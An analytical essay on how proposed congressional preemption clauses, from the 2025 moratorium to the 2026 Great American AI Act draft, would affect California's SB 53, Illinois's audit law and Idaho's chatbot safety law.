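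The timing exaggerates the change somewhat. Republicans or an AI company helped write all four earlier proposals in the table, while Democrats wrote most of the December ones, so part of the difference comes from who wrote them. Beyer's group must also have begun work before the election. Drafts are opening positions, and sponsors of a bill that cannot pass before January can ask for everything they want. Trump can veto a bill in 2027, and most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could again ask for preemption in exchange for their support. Still, Democrats will start negotiating from a text without preemption, whereas in June Trahan started from one that broadly blocked state laws.

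Child safety politics had a smaller effect, mostly on how much state law the bills would override. The June draft had no provisions for children, and critics attacked it for that. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act expressly preserved state laws protecting minors. Bullock had suggested that child-safety advocates might become neutral or supportive if the bill clearly affected only frontier laws, and the new clause was probably an attempt to win them over. But it did not preserve the state frontier laws that many of the draft's other critics were defending.

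There is one sign, though a weak one, that child safety delayed frontier legislation by taking up committee time. Cruz canceled a committee session on bills before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, and in September he said only that the committee might hold another. But the frontier negotiators still had not published a text by mid-September, and Cruz may have had other reasons for canceling. The negotiations continued, and the proposals that emerged that autumn gave the government more power over frontier models than the June draft had.

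## What each proposed preemption clause would do to frontier AI rules

By December 2026, congressional proposals on state AI law ranged from the 2025 moratorium to bills that would leave every stricter state rule in force. A proposal's effect on a particular state rule depends on a few words in its preemption clause, and lawyers disagree about what some of those words mean.

Four state rules are enough to show how the clauses differ. Three apply to frontier developers: California's SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and to report incidents, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The fourth is a chatbot law, the Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires anyone who offers a chatbot to the public to disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators must also have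 a protocol for referring users who mention suicide to a crisis service. For minors, they must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images, claiming to be human or simulating emotional dependence. The state attorney general can seek $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, or actual damages if higher.

In the table, "clear" means the text settles the question, "likely" means one reading is stronger, and "disputed" means published readings conflict or nobody has published the wording. The last three rows assume the clause comes with the package Senator Blackburn was negotiating in June 2026, which reportedly contained child safety rules but no frontier AI rules.

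| Clause | SB 53 framework | SB 53 incident reports | Illinois audits | Idaho chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked (clear) | Blocked (clear) | Blocked (clear) | Blocked (clear) |
| Moratorium with the child safety exception, June 2025 | Blocked (clear) | Blocked (clear) | Blocked (clear) | Disputed |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocked (clear) | Disputed | Blocked (likely) | Disputed |
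| Subject-matter preemption, June 2026 talks | Survives (likely) | Survives (likely) | Survives (likely) | Disputed |
| Conflict preemption | Survives (clear) | Survives (clear) | Survives (clear) | Survives (likely) |
| Federal floor | Survives (clear) | Survives (clear) | Survives (clear) | Survives (clear) |

### The moratorium and its exceptions

The House moratorium covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by DLA Piper. All four rules regulate AI by name, and even a duty to publish a document fits "otherwise regulating". The exception for laws with criminal penalties would not have applied, since all four rely on civil penalties.

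The exception for generally applicable laws probably would not protect frontier AI rules either. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock 2025) reaches only one firm conclusion, that the phrase describes laws that do not single out AI, so SB 53 would probably fail the test. Idaho's law would fail for the same reason. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to place, because it bans copying a performer's voice by any technology but lawmakers passed it with AI in mind. Just Security compares the phrase to one in religious freedom cases, where courts ask whether a law singles out religious conduct, and warns that courts may apply it to AI in ways Congress did not expect.

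The Blackburn-Cruz exception of June 2025 listed "child online safety" as an example of general law, so states could have argued that it protected laws like Idaho's. But a chatbot law puts its whole burden on AI, so the limit on such burdens would probably have left it unprotected, as Arnold and Bullock expected for the ELVIS Act. The R Street Institute, by contrast, expected states to stretch the exception to cover whatever they wanted to pass. California could not have stretched it to cover SB 53, because nothing on the list resembles a law on catastrophic risk.

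### "Relating to", "expressly regulates" and "specifically regulating"

Suppose a federal clause prohibits states from regulating AI model development, and a state then bans cloud companies from selling access to any model whose developer has not hired an outside auditor. The state law applies to sellers, but a developer who wants customers in that state has to get an audit.

If the federal clause preempts laws "relating to" development, it blocks a state law that regulates sales, because that law has an obvious connection with development. The state law survives if the clause preempts only a law that "expressly regulates" development. Bullock explains that under this phrase, which Congress used in the CAN-SPAM Act, courts look at what the state law regulates on its face, which here is sales. Under a functional test, where a court asks what the law does in practice, the state would probably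 lose.

The Supreme Court used a functional test in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that could not walk, and had banned the sale of their meat. Federal law bars states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that the sales ban regulated commerce, which states can normally do. The Court unanimously rejected this argument because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could control any slaughterhouse practice by banning the sale of meat produced that way. The Court accepted that states could usually regulate what slaughterhouses sell, so a sales rule does not always count as a production rule.

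The Great American AI Act draft uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which Bullock could not find in any existing preemption law, so no precedent settles its meaning. He thinks it is narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly regulates", and he expects courts to apply a functional test as they did in *Harris*.

States could answer this in two ways using the rest of the draft. The preemption section in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says its purpose is to preempt regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which suggests that a side effect on development is not enough for preemption. It also preserves state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including laws on how companies distribute and offer AI products. A company citing *Harris* would have to explain why that exception did not cover the state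 law it was challenging.

### When a rule about a product is a rule about development

A chatbot's behavior comes partly from how its developer trained the underlying model, so a rule about what the chatbot may say can force a change in training. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses this point in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). ARI argues that companies that build products on somebody else's model cannot see its training data or change its weights, so only the developer can make it safe. It therefore considers state bans on chatbots that can encourage self-harm development rules "by definition", and thinks the draft would block them. It makes the same argument about laws against addictive algorithms and copied voices.

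Bullock also thinks the draft might reach some chatbot laws, but is more cautious and counts Idaho's as uncertain. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter post written in reply, objects that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft refers to the development of an AI *model*. The draft treats the model as the trained weights. A chatbot is a system built around those weights, and an operator can change it without training, by adding output filters, crisis referrals, age settings or standing instructions for the model. Many operators do not train models. Idaho's law also exempts a model's developer from liability when another company runs the chatbot.

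The reply is persuasive about Idaho's law, which requires reasonable measures, not a particular result. A filter that catches most sexual content is a reasonable measure even if it misses some. A law under which a chatbot must not be *capable* of encouraging self-harm is more vulnerable to preemption, because filters miss some content and a company might be able to comply only through training. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law against developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Out of Control answers that the Texas law is about systems, and that the state cannot seek civil penalties until a system has been deployed.

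The broader reading has some support from the draft's sponsor. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists part of California's SB 942 among the laws that the draft would preempt. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video that their products generate. Trahan's office put this rule under the heading of model development, even though it governs the output of a finished product. The same document also promises to preserve state laws on deployment and use, but neither statement would bind a court.

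ARI opposes preemption and has a reason to emphasize how much the clause would block, while supporters of a deal have a reason to describe it as narrow. If the draft had become law, the two sides would probably have switched positions on how broadly to read it. In court, an AI company fighting a chatbot law would have argued for the broad reading, and state attorneys general would have quoted Out of Control to support the narrow one.

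SB 53's framework duty closely fits the draft's definition of development, which includes deciding before deployment whether a model meets safety thresholds. Illinois's audits check whether a developer has kept its promises about conduct before and after release, so a court could in theory save part of the audit requirement. But Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the draft would federalize. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper likewise treats all three state frontier laws as exposed to preemption, but expects laws on companion chatbots to survive.

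Incident reports are harder to classify because an incident involving a released model happens after deployment, and the draft preserves state laws on activities after deployment. Kraus makes this distinction when analyzing the White House's similar proposal to stop states from regulating AI development, and concludes that SB 53's frameworks are more likely to be preempted than its incident reports. ARI disagrees because only a developer has the information to report, and Trahan's office lists SB 53 without separating its parts. A court might block the duty to report a theft of weights during training but keep the duty to report an attack carried out with a public model.

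The largest gap in the draft concerns models that a company uses only internally. The draft defines "deploy" as making a model available for use, without specifying to whom. California could argue that giving a model to employees counts as deployment, and that its rules on internal use therefore survive. The company would reply that the model is still in development. The House moratorium had a similar gap, because it covered only models that had entered interstate commerce, and a model that never leaves its developer may not have done so. The "clear" entries for SB 53's framework are therefore most reliable for models that the public can use.

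### Subject-matter preemption, conflict preemption and a floor

The terms of the June 2026 talks are uncertain partly because people used different legal terms for the same deal. Blackburn's office called it subject-matter preemption, and her spokesperson told Axios that it was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". Joel Thayer, who heads the Digital Progress Institute, a technology policy group, took the deal described in public reporting to be conflict preemption. He recommends that approach in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) because it would let states keep filling gaps in federal law.

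Suppose the federal package requires online services to take reasonable care to protect minors from self-harm, and Idaho requires a protocol for suicidal users. A company could easily do both, so Idaho's rule would probably survive conflict preemption. It might still fail if a court found that Congress wanted to give companies a choice of methods, the reasoning that defeated the Honda driver's airbag suit in 2000. Under subject-matter preemption, the outcome would depend on how the clause names its subject, even though the two rules are compatible. Idaho's law would be blocked if the subject were "protecting minors online" but would survive if it were "the design of social media".

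Subject-matter preemption would spare the frontier rules only as long as the package did not address their subject. If negotiators added a line telling CAISI to publish voluntary guidance on catastrophic risk, companies could argue that Congress had covered the subject and ask courts to block SB 53, without having accepted any new duty. Trahan's office defended the partial preemption of SB 942 in much this way, noting that the draft told a federal agency to develop voluntary standards "in lieu of" government mandates. Adding a modest frontier clause to a popular child safety bill could therefore do more harm if the clause stayed in than if negotiators deleted it, which is how Leicht thought they would defeat the strategy.

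A federal floor avoids these disputes because it expressly lets states go further. Thayer objects that a floor does little about the differences between state laws, which are why companies want preemption. Conflict preemption would also leave most state frontier rules in place, even if Congress passed strong frontier rules of its own. A developer facing a 15-day federal deadline for incident reports and a 72-hour deadline in Illinois can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. The developer could still argue that Congress chose 15 days to give companies time to investigate, and that a shorter state deadline defeats that purpose.

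### Exceptions for children leave frontier rules exposed

The exception for child safety laws changes one cell in the moratorium's row, and the moratorium blocks the three frontier rules with or without it. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 followed the same pattern, and Blackburn's March 2026 draft may have too. Blackburn's draft left states free to protect minors more strictly, but Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* describes it as preempting state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

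Thayer argues that Congress must "earn" broad preemption. If it wants to remove the states from AI regulation altogether, he writes, it owes the public four things: age checks on pornography sites, parental consent for app downloads, a duty of care for platforms, and a right to sue chatbot companies. All four concern children, because he was writing about online child safety and not AI policy as a whole, but the preemption he describes would also cover frontier AI rules.

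A clause aimed at frontier developers can still put child safety laws at risk. Under the Great American AI Act draft, it is disputed whether Idaho's law would survive and doubtful that the Texas law would, although Trahan's office meant to preserve laws on child abuse material. Child safety groups therefore have their own reason to oppose such a clause, and their opposition also protects SB 53. If sponsors add an exception that satisfies those groups, frontier rules lose that protection.

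The asymmetry does not hold under the subject-matter preemption reported in June 2026. Idaho's law is at greater risk there than SB 53 because the package was about children and the negotiators had left frontier rules out.

### How drafting changes would alter the results

Three changes to the Great American AI Act draft would have made a large difference: the one-to-one preemption that Bullock recommends, a delay in preemption that kept state duties in force until the federal ones began, and an expiry date for the preemption but not for the federal duties.

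| Version | SB 53 framework | SB 53 incident reports | Illinois audits | Idaho chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | Blocked at signing | Disputed | Blocked at signing (likely) | Disputed |
| One-to-one | Federal frameworks replace it | Federal reports replace them | Federal audits replace them | Survives |
| One-to-one with a delayed trigger | Survives until federal frameworks are due, up to a year | Survive until CAISI can receive reports, due in 180 days | Survive until federal audits begin | Survives |
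| Preemption alone expires after three years | State can enforce it again | State can enforce them again | State can enforce them again | Any block ends |

A one-to-one clause could bar states from requiring frameworks, incident reports or audits "to the extent that" the federal law requires them from the same developer. Under that wording, states could require things the draft did not, such as safety tests before release or the ability to shut a model down. This answers much of Bullock's worry about laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, though a state could not shorten the federal deadline for incident reports.

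However, a federal duty can have the same name as a state one and work differently. The draft's audit rules are mostly stricter than Illinois's, but they would also make licensed auditors immune from lawsuits, under state and federal law, over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. People could not sue the auditor over destroyed property. The threat of losing their licenses may be enough to keep auditors careful, but a comparison with Illinois's rules should count the immunity as a disadvantage.

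The draft's audit section would also limit how states could enforce the federal rules. Once the federal attorney general had sued a developer over a violation, no state could start its own suit over the same violation until that case ended, and any state suit already under way would stop. Trahan's office says that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", but a federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case to block state suits.

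The delayed trigger would close the gap between state and federal rules and change companies' incentives. The food industry got its preemption at once in 2016, so it had no reason to hurry the Agriculture Department. AI companies that had to wait for CAISI's rules before escaping state law would have a reason to press for quick rules, but also for weak ones. The trigger therefore works best if Congress writes the main duties into the statute, as it did with lead in toys.

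Trahan's office says that the draft's three-year limit on preemption would force Congress to stay engaged, but the federal audit duty would end on the same day. If the president had signed the draft in January 2027, developers would have gone through about four rounds of federal audits before both the audit duty and preemption lapsed in January 2030. Illinois could probably have enforced its own law again without a new vote, since preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. But the draft also bars states from letting such laws "continue in effect", so a developer might argue that Illinois had to pass its law again.

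If the preemption expired but the federal duties did not, as in Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, companies would have to return to Congress and offer something for its renewal, as lenders did in 2003. But sponsors could put the renewal into a must-pass bill, as they repeatedly did with the internet tax ban, and then companies would not have to offer anything.
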